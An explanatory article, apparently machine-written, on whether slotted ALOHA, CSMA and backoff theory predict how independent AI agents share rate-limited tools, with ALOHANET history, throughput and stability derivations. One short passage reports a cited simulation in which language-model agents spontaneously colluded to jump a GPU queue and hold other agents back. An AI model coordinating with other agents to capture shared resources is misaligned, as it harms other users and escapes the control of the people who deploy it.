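# Do slotted ALOHA and CSMA predict how independent AI agents share a congested resource?

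## The question and the assumptions behind it

Slotted ALOHA and carrier-sense multiple access (CSMA) are rules that let many radio transmitters share one channel without anything assigning turns. Slotted ALOHA divides time into fixed slots, and whether a transmitter with something to send does so in a given slot depends partly on chance. Under CSMA, a transmitter first checks whether the channel is busy. For idealised versions of both, engineers have worked out how often transmissions collide, how much traffic gets through, and when retransmissions overload the channel.

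AI agents now work in conditions that look much like those of radio terminals sharing a channel. Many run at once and use the same services, often without knowing what the others are about to do. If the radio results applied to agents, an engineer could use a fifty-year-old formula to calculate how many agents a service can support and what each should do after a failure. Whether they apply depends on assumptions that were reasonable for radio terminals in Hawaii but are less obviously so for AI agents.

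### One channel, many terminals

In September 1968 the University of Hawaii began planning a radio network to connect its main campus near Honolulu with a college in Hilo and five community colleges spread over four islands. The network was meant to let people at all these sites use the central computer. The first unit went into operation in June 1971, according to *Development of the ALOHANET*, a memoir by the project's leader (Abramson, 1985).

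Messages from the computer to the terminals were easy to handle, since a single machine sent them all and could queue them. Messages in the other direction were harder, because many terminals, each with its own user, had to reach the same receiver on the same frequency.

Engineers at the time would normally have given each terminal a fixed share of the channel. Abramson (1970) explained in *The ALOHA System* that this share would sit idle nearly all the time, because a person typing produces short bursts with long silences between them. A typical terminal averaged 1 to 10 bits per second on a line that could carry 2,400 to 9,600. Polling the terminals in turn, or having a central controller assign the channel, would have complicated the equipment at every terminal without eliminating the waste.

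So the project used a cruder method, in which a terminal sent its packet (a short block of data, at first fixed at 704 bits) as soon as it had one. The central computer acknowledged each packet that arrived intact, and a terminal that received no acknowledgement within a set time sent its packet again. If two packets overlapped in the air, they corrupted each other and both terminals had to resend.

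The team chose this scheme at a meeting in 1969, largely because it was simple, and worked out its capacity only several weeks later. By the time of the 1970 report, it was clear that more active terminals would cause more overlaps and therefore more repeats, until the channel "clogs up with repeated packets". Abramson put the limit at about 160 active terminals, each sending one packet every 30 seconds. Lawrence Roberts, who directed the project's funding at the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, then derived the capacity of the slotted version, in which transmitters start only at the ticks of a shared clock. Slotted ALOHA is still used in satellite links and the Internet of Things, according to *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues, 2026).

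### Timetables, schedulers and random access

Medium access control (MAC) is network engineers' name for the general problem of dividing a shared medium among its users. *Data Networks*, a standard textbook by Bertsekas and Gallager, describes it as a queueing problem in which each transmitter holds its own queue of packets and the channel is the one server for all of them. Ideally the server would treat the separate queues as one. Most of the difficulty arises because the server lacks information about which transmitters have packets waiting, and the transmitters lack information about one another.

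A *sharer* is anything that competes for the resource, such as a radio transmitter or an AI agent, and N is the number of sharers. A *slot* is a fixed unit of time in which a sharer either sends or stays silent.

The simplest way to avoid clashes is a timetable. *Sharing a Channel* (2012), a set of MIT lecture notes, numbers the sharers from 0 to N − 1 and lets sharer i send in slot t only if t divided by N leaves the remainder i. No two sharers ever clash, and all get the same number of turns. But a turn is lost whenever its owner has nothing to send, and someone has to redraw the timetable each time a sharer joins or leaves, which is awkward if nobody is in charge.

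A *central scheduler* is a component that decides which sharer may use the resource and when. It can skip sharers that have nothing to send, but it must find out who is waiting, and every sharer must accept its decisions. *Random access* uses neither a timetable nor a scheduler. Each sharer decides for itself, partly by chance, when to send, so it can often send at once but sometimes clashes with others.

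Which method is better depends on the traffic. If all the sharers are busy all the time, a timetable is much better because no turn is wasted. Random access is useful when demand is patchy. Gallager (1985) argued in *Perspective on Multiaccess Channels* that this is the usual condition of a shared channel, where only a few transmitters have anything to send at any moment.

### AI agents at a shared service

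An *AI agent* is a program in which a trained model chooses actions over many steps. An action can be a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a test runner, or to an API, the interface through which one program requests a service from another. An agent's demand is bursty, much as a typist's was, because the agent makes a call, waits for the answer, works on it, and then calls again.

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, describe starting 11 coding agents at once on April 15, 2026, all on one API key (the credential by which a service identifies an account and counts its requests). Three of the agents failed, two when the connection was reset and one on a server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens, the units of text in which model use is metered, and all of that work was lost. The service could have handled all 11 agents one after another. The authors believe that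 starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. This is an estimate, since they describe no rerun with staggered starts, but it fits their observation that the other eight agents happened to spread their requests out.

In that case one team owned all the agents, and its remedy was a central scheduler, a program that sits between the agents and the service and decides when each request goes through. Anyone who owns all the agents can nearly always do this. The radio model becomes more interesting when the agents belong to different developers, who have no common scheduler and no reason to share their plans. GitHub, the code-hosting company, faces this situation on a large scale. According to Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*, GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, reported 90 million merged code changes a month and raised the company's expansion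 target from 10 times its capacity to 30, naming agent-driven development as the cause. Those agents work for many different people, but their jobs enter the same build queues, where new code waits for a machine to compile and test it.

Agents that share a pool of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, face the same problem, but they may also work together against other agents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated language-model agents competing for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours, with the option to pay a fee for a guaranteed place in the queue. In some runs, two agents moved each other forward and held the rest back without being told to cooperate, which ALOHA's radio terminals in Hawaii could not have done.

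In a small example, ten AI agents, each from a different developer, share one tool that can serve one call per slot. In the radio model's terms, N is 10 and the *capacity* C, the number of requests the resource can serve in one slot, is 1. An agent with a call waiting makes it in a given slot with probability p, the *request probability*. The *offered load* G is the average number of attempts per slot, including repeats. If all ten agents have calls waiting and p is 0.2, G is 2, twice what the tool can serve. *Throughput* is the average number of calls the tool serves per slot, which cannot exceed 1 here.

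With a timetable, ten busy agents would fill every slot. If only one of them had work to do, it would get one slot in ten and the other nine would be wasted. With random access, that agent could call whenever it had work, but calls would start to collide once the other nine had work too.

### Five assumptions

Textbooks list the slotted model's assumptions differently, and some, such as packets of equal length, mainly simplify the algebra. Five assumptions matter for the comparison with AI agents.

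1. **Overlapping requests destroy one another.** When two or more radio transmissions meet in a slot, the receiver gets nothing useful from any of them. This is a *collision*. The broader term *overload* covers any slot with more requests than the capacity, whatever then happens to them. If two of the ten agents call in the same slot, the tool may well serve one and make the other wait, or turn it away. Many services turn callers away by design: they set a *rate limit*, a cap on requests per unit of time, and refuse the excess, usually with the error code HTTP 429.

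2. **Senders follow the given rule.** In Hawaii this was hardly an assumption at all. The project built the box that attached each terminal to the radio, and the box handled the repeats, so a user in a hurry could not easily make it send more often. The ten developers in the example each write their own retry code. Even agents with a single owner can stray. At Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had agents coordinate through a shared file that only one of them could lock at a time. Some forgot to release the lock, and others changed the file without taking it.

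3. **Their random choices are independent.** Whether one sharer sends in a slot must reveal nothing about whether another does. Separate people typing on separate islands come close to this. Ten agents that run on the same model, with similar instructions and the same default waiting time after an error, may not.

4. **The rule is fixed.** A fixed rule can still respond to events. It may prescribe *backoff*, for instance, which means waiting longer, on average, after each failed attempt. The assumption rules out sharers that revise the rule itself in the light of what has paid off. Szczech and colleagues study sharers of exactly that kind: small learning programs that earn a point for a successful transmission, lose one for a collision, and adjust how often they send.

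5. **The only signal between senders is the channel itself.** A sharer learns that its own attempt succeeded or failed, and in some versions whether the channel is busy or idle. It has no other way to find out about the rest. AI agents can often write to one another, in ordinary language if need be, and could in principle agree on a timetable.

Later sections test each of the five against simulations, experiments with language-model agents and measurements of rate-limited services.

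One failed assumption is not enough reason to discard the radio results, though, because the assumptions were never strictly true of radio. In 1970 Abramson called the total loss of overlapping packets a "pessimistic assumption", and a receiver can sometimes pick out one of two overlapping signals. He also treated the sending times as independent, while conceding that retransmissions made this mathematically inconsistent. Two simulations still agreed closely with his formula as long as the channel was not too heavily loaded. For AI agents, then, it matters which results depend on the assumption that fails, and how much they change when it does.

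### Three meanings of "predict"

Slotted ALOHA and CSMA could be said to predict the behaviour of AI agents in three senses, some much stricter than others.

The strictest reading is that **the numbers carry over**. The best-known number is slotted ALOHA's ceiling of about 37% of slots carrying a successful transmission when there are many sharers, however well they choose p. A similar ceiling for the ten agents would mean that the tool did useful work in little more than a third of its slots at best. This is easy to test. If uncoordinated agents kept a real tool busy 90% of the time while sharing it evenly, the number would be wrong for that tool.

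A weaker claim is that **the shape of the throughput curve carries over**, even if the peak at an AI service is not 37%. On an ALOHA channel, throughput rises with offered load, peaks and then falls, because past the peak extra attempts mostly collide. If an AI service followed the same curve, demand beyond a certain point would reduce the work done. That would worry its operator much more than throughput that rose and levelled off. The 11-agent incident can't show which curve applies, because it gives one point at one level of load, and telling the curves apart takes measurements at many levels.

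The most modest claim is that **the design advice carries over** to AI agents: choosing sending times partly at random and backing off after failures. Agyemang and colleagues explain that if a service refuses ten agents at the same moment and each retries on its own, the ten retries can arrive together and exceed the limit again. The usual remedy is *jitter*, a random addition to each waiting time. Abramson had already noted in a footnote that two terminals whose packets have collided must wait for different lengths of time, or they will keep colliding. The agreement is suggestive, but the two discoveries are not independent, because HiveMind's design borrows openly from network engineering.

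Spreading out retries may help even at a service whose maximum throughput is far from the 37% that slotted ALOHA predicts. The same advice can also fail where the model's predictions are accurate. If the tool behaved exactly like a radio channel and nine of the ten agents backed off, the tenth would get more calls through by ignoring the advice, and its developer might see no reason to change it.

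## Collisions and throughput in slotted ALOHA

The 37% ceiling comes from a short calculation. Suppose N sharers all have something to send, and each sends in a given slot with the same probability p, independently of the others. A transmission succeeds only if exactly one of them sends in that slot.

### The chance that exactly one sends

Take one particular sharer. It sends with probability p, and each of the other N − 1 stays silent with probability 1 − p. Since the choices are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that this sharer sends alone is p(1 − p)^(N−1). Any of the N could be the lone sender, and two of them can't both be alone in the same slot, so their chances add:

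chance of a success = Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

A slot carries one success or none, so this is also the throughput.

A larger p makes it more likely that someone sends in a slot, but also more likely that two or more send and collide. The derivative of throughput with respect to p is N(1 − p)^(N−2)(1 − Np), which is positive when p is below 1/N and negative above it. Throughput therefore peaks at p = 1/N, where the sharers together average one attempt per slot.

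Peak throughput with N sharers is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1). That gives 0.5 for two sharers, 0.410 for five, 0.387 for ten and 0.370 for a hundred. As N grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368.

With many sharers at the best p, about 37% of slots are empty and 26% contain a collision, so collisions account for less than half of the wasted slots. Lowering p would prevent some collisions but leave more slots empty, and raising it would do the reverse.

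### Large populations, with and without slots

Radio engineers usually write the result in terms of the offered load G, which here equals Np. In *Packet switching with satellites* (1973), Abramson held G fixed while letting the number of users grow without limit, and the throughput became Ge^(−G), where e^(−G) is the probability that an attempt avoids a collision. Throughput in this limit depends only on G, so a thousand terminals load the channel as much as a hundred that each send ten times as often. Throughput still peaks at 1/e, when G = 1.

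The original Hawaiian channel had no slots and could carry only half as much as a slotted one. In Abramson's 1970 analysis, a packet of duration T fails if another packet starts less than T before or after it, so it needs a clear window of 2T. The chance of a clear window is e^(−2G), so the throughput is Ge^(−2G), which peaks at 1/(2e), or about 0.184, when G = 0.5. Roberts (1972), in *ALOHA Packet System With and Without Slots and Capture*, showed that slots cut the window to T, because a packet can then collide only with packets that became ready during the same preceding slot.

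Abramson's limit of about 160 terminals follows from that number, because each active terminal occupied the channel for 34 milliseconds in every 30 seconds, and 162 such terminals add up to 18.4% of the time. Kuo (1981), in *Computer Networks*, estimated that ALOHANET's 9,600-bit-per-second channel could have supported 100 to 500 active teletypes, depending on how often they sent and how long their packets were. To estimate how many agents a tool can support, an operator likewise needs to know how often the agents send requests and how long each request occupies the tool.

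Agents don't normally start their calls on the ticks of a shared clock, so unslotted ALOHA's maximum throughput of 18% is the closer comparison, if their calls destroy one another at all. Slots might not help them much either. Roberts noted that a slot must be slightly longer than a packet to allow for timing errors, and that slotting loses its advantage once slots are twice as long as packets. Agents' calls can vary greatly in length, unlike ALOHANET's fixed packets, so slots long enough for the slowest call could easily be twice as long as the average call. At light loads, slotting makes little difference. When G is 0.05, throughput is 0.048 with slots and 0.045 without.

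### What a wrong estimate of N costs

The best p depends on N, which an agent may not know. The earlier example, in which ten agents all have calls waiting for a tool that serves one call per slot, shows how much a wrong guess at N reduces throughput if the tool behaves like a radio channel.

| p | Offered load G | Empty slots | Throughput | Slots with a collision | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
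| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.817 | 0.167 | 0.016 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.315 | 0.086 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.349 | 0.387 | 0.264 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.107 | 0.268 | 0.624 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.0098 | 0.989 | 512 |

Agents that call half as often as they should lose about a fifth of the best throughput, and agents that call twice as often lose just under a third. These losses are tolerable, but p = 0.5, which is optimal for two agents, is far too high for ten. At that rate, the tool completes about one call every hundred slots, and an agent makes an average of 512 attempts per success.

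Overestimating the number of agents by the same factor does much less harm. At p = 0.02, which would be optimal for fifty agents, ten agents still get 43% of their best throughput. An agent that is unsure how many others are calling should therefore guess high.

N should count only the agents that currently have something to send, and this number keeps changing when demand is bursty. *Self-Adaptive Threshold ALOHA* (2026) sets the best sending probability at one divided by the number of currently active users, and has each transmitter adjust its own probability based on its estimate of the network's state. If only two of the ten agents have work, p = 0.1 gives a throughput of 0.18, compared with the 0.5 they could achieve. A compromise of p = 0.2 gives 0.32 when two agents are busy and 0.268 when all ten are. This works reasonably well across that range, but no fixed p could cope with a range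 from two agents to two hundred.

So an agent mainly needs to know roughly how many others are active. It doesn't need their identities or plans, and an estimate within a factor of two is good enough. Even that may be hard to get, because a developer writing retry code for one agent may have no way of telling whether two or twenty other agents are calling the tool.

Practical protocols can work without knowing how many devices share the channel. *Throughput and Delay Performance of Slotted Aloha in SmartBANs under Saturation Conditions* (2026) describes one example, SmartBAN, a current European standard for networks of body-worn devices. A device sends a new packet with a relatively high probability, which falls to a set minimum after a certain number of retransmissions. Each failure suggests that the channel is crowded, so lowering the probability is a form of backoff. Whether this keeps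 a backlog from growing is a separate problem from finding the best p for a known number of sharers. Agents can also learn p by trial and error.

### Collisions, overload and delay

The formula counts every overload as a collision. Kleinrock and Lam, in *Packet-switching in a slotted satellite channel* (1973), wrote that a shared system can either discard conflicting demands, as ALOHA did, or store them and serve them in some order. The ARPA network, the wired computer network of the same period, stored them because storage was cheap at the point where the demands conflicted.

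At p = 0.2, two or more of the ten agents call in 62% of slots. A radio channel would waste all of those slots. A tool that queued the calls would work at full capacity during the overload, and the excess calls would be delayed.

An agent can be delayed without a collision or an overload. Under a timetable, one of the ten agents may wait nine slots for its turn while no other agent is calling. Under random access with p = 0.1, when all ten agents are busy, each succeeds on average once every 26 slots, compared with once every ten under the timetable.

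Running a slotted channel near its maximum throughput greatly increases delay. In Kleinrock and Lam's model, a sender whose packet collides resends it in one of the next K slots, chosen at random. A larger K makes another collision less likely but lengthens the wait, and throughput reaches its maximum of 0.368 only as K and the average delay go to infinity. They found that pushing throughput much above 0.360 gained almost nothing and increased delay enormously. Roberts recommended operating where half of all attempts succeed, which gives a throughput of 0.347 and an average of two transmissions per packet.

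A slow response is therefore poor evidence that a tool behaves like an ALOHA channel. Calls take a long time both on a channel full of collisions and at a tool that completes a call in every slot but has a long queue.

### What the ceiling assumes

The 1/e limit applies when many senders all use the same sending probability p, ignore earlier slots and don't check the channel before sending. Without those restrictions, the same channel can carry far more.

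Slotted ALOHA can carry more traffic when users send at different rates. Abramson showed in 1973 that when the users' sending probabilities add up to 1, no user can get more through without another getting less. For two users with probabilities g and 1 − g, total throughput is g² + (1 − g)². This is 0.5 if they are equal, 0.82 if one sends with probability 0.9, and 1 if one sends all the time and the other never does. Kleinrock and Lam explained that throughput rises because a single user can schedule its own packets, so it never collides with itself. Abramson presented the extra capacity as a benefit for networks in which a few users send large files and many others type short messages. *The throughput of packet broadcasting channels* (1977) brought such mixtures of data rates into a unified theory.

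A timetable reaches a throughput of 1 when everyone is busy, because each sharer counts the slots and sends only in its own. Plain slotted ALOHA keeps no memory of past slots, but random access can gain some of this order by adding it. Under the rule in *Self-Adaptive Threshold ALOHA*, a transmitter that succeeds stays silent for a set number of slots. When the wait ends, it always sends while the other active transmitters hold back, so an earlier success in effect reserves a later slot. The reservation fails if two transmitters start with the same count, because they then finish waiting together and collide.

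**No sensing.** CSMA removes this restriction.

Throughput also depends on the receiver. Roberts calculated that a good FM receiver, which can pick out the stronger of two overlapping signals, would raise throughput at the recommended operating point from about 35% to 60% for stations spread evenly around it. *Unsourced Random Access* (2025) still gives 1/e as the upper limit for slotted ALOHA, but it also discusses collision-resolution algorithms that may exceed it.

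Even where the ceiling holds, other losses may matter more than wasted slots. Abramson pointed out that a satellite uses transmitting power only while it relays a packet, so a lightly used channel can be attractive if power is scarcer than time. Similarly, an empty slot at a tool may matter little to its operator, while a failed call can make an agent lose the work that led up to it.

### Throughput and fairness

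Throughput alone can't distinguish a timetable that gives every sender a turn from a single sender holding the channel all the time, because both reach a throughput of 1. In the second case, the other senders get nothing. This is an extreme *monopoly outcome*, a state in which one or a few sharers use the resource all the time and the rest give up.

The usual remedy is to report a second number, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984) proposed in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*. If n sharers receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, Jain's fairness index is

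J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The fairness index equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount and 1/n when one of n sharers receives everything. If k sharers split the resource equally and the rest get nothing, it equals k/n. In the paper's example, someone has 20 dollars to distribute among 100 people. Giving each person 20 cents scores 1, and giving ten people two dollars each scores 0.1.

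They preferred this index to older measures for practical reasons. The variance of the amounts grows 10,000-fold if they are counted in cents instead of dollars. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest leaves out every share in between. Engineers still use the index to assess load balancing and tune congestion control, according to *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025).

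Throughput and J need to be read together. Suppose one of ten agents calls with probability 0.91 and the other nine each call with probability 0.01. The probabilities add up to 1, as Abramson's condition requires, and throughput is 0.84, more than twice what equal agents can achieve. But the first agent gets over 99% of the completed calls, and J is 0.10, barely above the minimum for ten sharers. If all ten agents call with probability 0.5, they get equal shares in the long run and J is 1, but the tool completes hardly any calls.

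J also depends on the length of the measurement period. Only one agent can succeed in each slot, so J over a single successful slot is 0.1 even with a perfect timetable. If the agents took turns holding the tool for a hundred slots each, J would be 0.1 over the first hundred slots and 1 over a thousand. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long an agent can wait.

Jain and his co-authors left open which quantity to equalise. Their candidates included response time and the fraction of each user's demand that the system meets. For agents with bursty work, the fraction of demand met is often the more sensible choice, because an agent that made three calls and had all three served is not treated unfairly if another that needed thirty gets more.

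## Backoff and stability

The throughput formula assumes a fixed number of sharers with something to send. On a real channel that number changes, because each success removes a waiting request and new requests keep arriving. The *backlog* is the number of requests still waiting. If requests arrive faster than the channel clears them, the backlog grows, which can cause more collisions and even fewer successes.

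A protocol is *stable* at a given arrival rate if the backlog does not grow without limit. New requests arrive at random, averaging λ per slot. Under the mathematician Frank Kelly's exact definition, the protocol is stable if an empty channel is certain to become empty again and the average time this takes is finite. Under an unstable protocol, the chance of finding the channel empty falls towards zero over time. No protocol can be stable when λ is above 1, because at most one request leaves in each slot.

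### Why a fixed request probability fails

Suppose that 0.2 new requests arrive per slot and that each waiting request, new or old, is sent with probability 0.1 in each slot. With 10 requests waiting, the chance of a success is 0.387 per slot, nearly twice the arrival rate, so the backlog shrinks. With 50 waiting, there are on average five attempts per slot and the chance of a success is only 0.029, so the backlog grows by about one request every six slots. The change from shrinking to growing happens at about 25 waiting requests.

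Below the tipping point of about 25 waiting requests, the backlog usually stays around two or three. But arrivals and collisions are random, so the backlog eventually passes 25. With 100 requests waiting, the channel completes one about every 3,400 slots, while about 680 new ones arrive in that time.

A smaller p moves the tipping point but doesn't remove it. At p = 0.01 it lies near 250, but the usual backlog rises to about 26, and requests wait about ten times as long even when nothing has gone wrong. If new senders keep appearing, no fixed p is stable at any positive arrival rate. *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2026) points out that in that case, with probability 1, only a finite number of requests ever get through.

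### Two regimes

In that example, new requests keep arriving however many are already waiting. Kleinrock and Lam later studied a channel with a fixed number of users, each either idle or waiting to resend one packet. A waiting user produces no new packets, so the backlog can't exceed the number of users. They found that such a channel can still move by chance between two regimes, one with a small backlog and short delays, and the other with nearly every user waiting and hardly any packets getting through.

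A hundred agents sharing a tool that behaves like a radio channel could show both regimes if each idle agent starts a new call with probability 0.002 per slot and each waiting agent repeats its call with probability 0.1. While most agents are idle, demand is again about 0.2 calls per slot, the backlog settles at two or three calls, and the tool keeps up. If the backlog rises above about 30, it keeps growing until almost all the agents are waiting, and the tool then completes fewer than one call per 3,000 slots. The agents follow the same rule in both regimes, and an operator who took measurements only while the backlog was small would have little warning of the collapse.

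Stability depends on the number of agents as well as their total demand. Fifty agents that each start calls twice as often produce the same 0.2 calls per slot when idle, but they have no bad regime because their backlog tends to shrink from any level above two.

Spreading resends over a longer period can remove the bad regime, but it lengthens waits in the good one. On one satellite channel that Lam analysed, resending in one of the next 10 slots worked best in normal conditions, but with about 400 users the channel needed a window of 200 slots to be stable. Lam compromised by setting the window to 10 slots after a packet's first collision, 100 after the second and 200 from the third onwards, so packets waited a long time only when the channel seemed crowded.

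### From fixed probabilities to backoff

Lam's rule is a form of backoff. In the version that mathematicians study, a *send sequence* p₀, p₁, p₂, … defines the protocol. A request that has collided k times goes out in each slot with probability pₖ, so it waits 1/pₖ slots on average before its next attempt. A fixed p is the special case in which all terms are equal.

The best-known sequence is *binary exponential backoff*, in which pₖ = 2^(−k). A new request goes out at once. After one collision it goes out with probability 1/2 per slot, after two with probability 1/4, and after ten it waits about a thousand slots on average. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs proposed this scheme for Ethernet, a wired local network whose stations don't know how many others have packets waiting (Goldberg and Lapinskas, 2022, *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates*).

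Mathematicians took about four decades to establish whether any send sequence is stable when each request contends independently. In 1987 Kelly and Iain MacPhee identified the sequences under which, with probability 1, only finitely many requests ever succeed. These include every sequence whose average waits grow more slowly than exponentially, such as *polynomial backoff*, where the wait grows as a power of k. They also include sequences with a capped wait. For example, retry code that stops lengthening its delay at 60 seconds but never gives up will, after a few failures, send with a fixed probability p.

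David Aldous proved in the same year that binary exponential backoff is unstable at every positive arrival rate, and conjectured that all other backoff protocols are too. In 2004 Goldberg and three colleagues proved the conjecture for arrival rates of 0.42 and above. In their 2022 paper, Goldberg and Lapinskas extended the proof to all positive rates for nearly every sequence of probabilities, including any that never increases and practically any that an engineer would write. The exceptions were unusual sequences that are mostly constant, with occasional exponentially long waits. In July 2026 Goldberg and Lapinskas proved these remaining cases, which completed the proof of Aldous's conjecture.

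### The idea of the proof

Bin k holds the waiting requests that have collided k times. If no request ever gets through, λ requests enter each bin per slot, each stays for 1/pₖ slots on average, and the bin fills up to about λ/pₖ requests. Each of these is sent with probability pₖ per slot, so a full bin produces λ attempts per slot, whatever pₖ is. Longer waits reduce how often each request is sent, but they increase the number of requests in the bin by the same factor.

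The load on the channel therefore depends on how many bins are full. At λ = 0.2, thirteen full bins produce 2.6 attempts per slot, and the channel completes about 0.19 requests per slot, slightly fewer than the 0.2 that arrive. The surplus starts to fill the next bin, which adds to the load. Under binary exponential backoff, bin k takes roughly 2^k slots to fill, so the load rises roughly as the logarithm of time. Aldous showed that the load has a positive probability of staying at least that high forever.

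Binary exponential backoff can still absorb a far larger backlog than a fixed p. Thirteen full bins hold about 1,600 requests, whereas the tipping point at p = 0.1 was 25.

Aldous's argument works only if the earlier bins stay full while the next one fills, and under some sequences they don't. Goldberg and Lapinskas give an example that alternates between constant p and exponential backoff, in ever-longer stretches. All the waiting requests gather infinitely often in one bin with a very long wait, and the channel then falls almost silent until the load builds up again. A proof therefore can't rely on the channel always being crowded.

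If the send sequence has infinitely many bins of this kind, the proof follows a single request. For any such bin with an average wait of W slots, a new request has a probability of at least W^(−6/7) of reaching it through repeated collisions. The request then waits about W slots, so the bin adds at least W^(1/7) slots to the average time before the channel is empty again. Because W grows without limit across these bins, that average is infinite.

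Otherwise, requests in a few bins with very long waits keep making enough attempts to block new requests, and the other bins refill after they run low. This is hard to analyze because whether one request succeeds depends on the others, so Goldberg and Lapinskas compare the channel with two simpler processes. In the first, requests stay in the system even after they succeed. The second deliberately overestimates how many have succeeded. With positive probability, the first process always contains some requests that are missing from the second. Those requests must still be waiting, so the channel never empties again.

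### Why Ethernet works all the same

Ethernet uses binary exponential backoff without collapsing, partly because the original version discarded a packet after 16 collisions, which departs from the theorem's assumptions. Goldberg and Lapinskas note that discarding requests after any fixed number of collisions makes every backoff protocol stable.

Ethernet also had a limited number of stations, at most 1,024 in the original design, and each kept its packets in a queue. Only the packet at the front of each queue contended for the channel, so at most 1,024 packets could contend at once, however many were waiting. Actual networks could be much smaller. *Ethernet: Distributed Packet Switching for Local Computer Networks*, an early report on the system, draws on experience with 100 nodes along a kilometre of cable.

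Queues also change which protocol is best. Johan Håstad, Tom Leighton and Brian Rogoff proved in 1996 that, with a large enough fixed number of queues, binary exponential backoff is unstable at arrival rates above 1/2, while polynomial backoff is stable at every rate below 1. Yet polynomial backoff is among the worst choices when every request contends separately instead of waiting in a queue. A developer choosing a retry rule for agents would need to know whether their requests queue or contend separately.

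### Protocols that hear more

Under backoff, a sender gets feedback only on whether its own attempts succeed. Senders that can also detect what happens in other slots can do much better, because they can estimate how crowded the channel is.

In *Decentralized Dynamic Control of a Multiaccess Broadcast Channel* (Hajek and Van Loon, 1982), every sender hears whether each slot was empty, carried a successful transmission or contained a collision. All waiting packets use the same request probability. The senders multiply it by one fixed factor after an empty slot, another after a success and a third after a collision, up to a maximum value. They aim for about one attempt per slot in total, so the probability falls as the backlog grows, although no sender has to count the backlog.

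Increases and decreases in p have to cancel out on average at that target, where empty slots outnumber collisions by about 37 to 26. If senders leave p alone after a success and raise it by 10% after an empty slot, they should cut it by about 12% after a collision. With suitable factors, the average delay is finite at any arrival rate below slotted ALOHA's ceiling of about 0.368, even if senders hear only every fifth slot. Methods that split colliding senders into smaller groups reach 0.487, but Hajek and Van Loon warn that they are much more sensitive to missing feedback.

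More recent protocols drop the assumption that requests arrive at random. *A Survey on Adversarial Contention Resolution* (Banicescu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which an adversary chooses the arrival times. One measure of success is the number of requests that have arrived so far divided by the number of slots in which at least one was waiting. A *constant-throughput* protocol keeps this ratio above some fixed positive number, however many requests arrive. In 2020 Michael Bender and colleagues achieved this with senders that can hear successes but can't tell silence from a collision. A later protocol, for senders that can tell the two apart, also withstands deliberate jamming and needs each sender to send or listen only rarely.

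An AI agent calling an API usually sees only whether its own calls succeed or fail. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2022) treat cloud services as a setting where it isn't reasonable to assume that senders listen constantly. But if a service published how often it had recently been idle or overloaded, agents could adjust p much as Hajek and Van Loon's senders do.

### Fixed pools and agents that start other agents

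The theorem does not apply to a fixed pool of agents that each make one call at a time, because ten such agents, for example, can never have more than ten calls waiting. A large pool can still fall into the bad regime, as the hundred agents did, so the work of Kleinrock and Lam applies better.

Agents that keep starting sub-agents, each with its own call to make and its own retry counter, fit the theorem's assumptions more closely. A new sub-agent has no record of earlier failures, so it begins with the highest request probability even if hundreds of others have already backed off. In 2022, Goldberg and Lapinskas described a similar case, in which an unknown number of users send requests to a struggling server. They noted that Amazon Web Services and Google Drive both advise users to apply exponential backoff.

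The resemblance depends on what triggers the sub-agents. If a parent agent waits for its sub-agents to finish before starting more, congestion slows the arrival of new calls, and the system behaves more like a fixed pool. If outside events such as customers' messages or newly submitted code trigger them, calls keep arriving while the backlog grows, as the theorem assumes.

The proof also assumes that overlapping calls all fail, which need not happen on a server, and that no sub-agent ever gives up. It covers rules under which a waiting request is sent with a fixed probability in each slot until its next attempt, whereas retry code often picks a random delay from a set range. Such code belongs to a broader class of rules, in which a sender learns only from its own attempts. It is not known whether any rule in that class is stable. Earlier work showed that none is stable at arrival rates above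 0.531, and Goldberg and Lapinskas expect that none is stable at any positive rate.

A developer can avoid the problem by copying Ethernet's queues. If each parent agent holds its sub-agents' calls in one queue and lets only the front call contend, the number of contenders can't exceed the number of parents. A limit on retries would also prevent an endless backlog, but it would leave some sub-agents without an answer.

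### How long instability takes

The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, and an unstable protocol can work well for a very long time first. Goldberg and Lapinskas's open questions include how long a channel takes to become congested and how it behaves until then. For some sequences, their proof guarantees only that the backlog grows at least in proportion to log log log *t*, where *t* is the number of slots elapsed, and this is still only about 1.3 after a billion billion slots.

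The time an unstable channel takes to reach its tipping point can depend heavily on the arrival rate. With a fixed p of 0.1, a rough calculation suggests that an initially empty channel takes millions of slots on average when 0.2 requests arrive per slot, but only a few thousand when 0.3 arrive. A job lasting a thousand slots would probably finish without trouble at the lower rate, but at the higher rate there is a real risk that the channel would reach its tipping point first.

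Pauses in demand also help. If new requests stopped when the backlog was 50, the channel would clear it in about 480 slots on average. A backlog of 100 would take tens of thousands of slots, so a pause is much more useful while the backlog is still small.

When a parent agent starts n sub-agents at once and then no more, binary exponential backoff will eventually clear the batch, so stability is not the main concern. Banicescu and colleagues report that clearing it takes at least on the order of n log n slots. At first the sub-agents collide so often that none succeeds for a period on the order of n/log n slots. Throughput over the whole batch falls in proportion to 1/log n, so a batch of a million would use the channel roughly half as efficiently as a batch of a thousand.

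## Checking before sending: CSMA and stale information

Under CSMA, a sharer listens before sending and waits if it hears another sharer, a check called *carrier sensing*. Some collisions still happen because signals take time to travel. A sharer that checks just after another has started sending may hear nothing and start sending too.

### What to do about a busy channel

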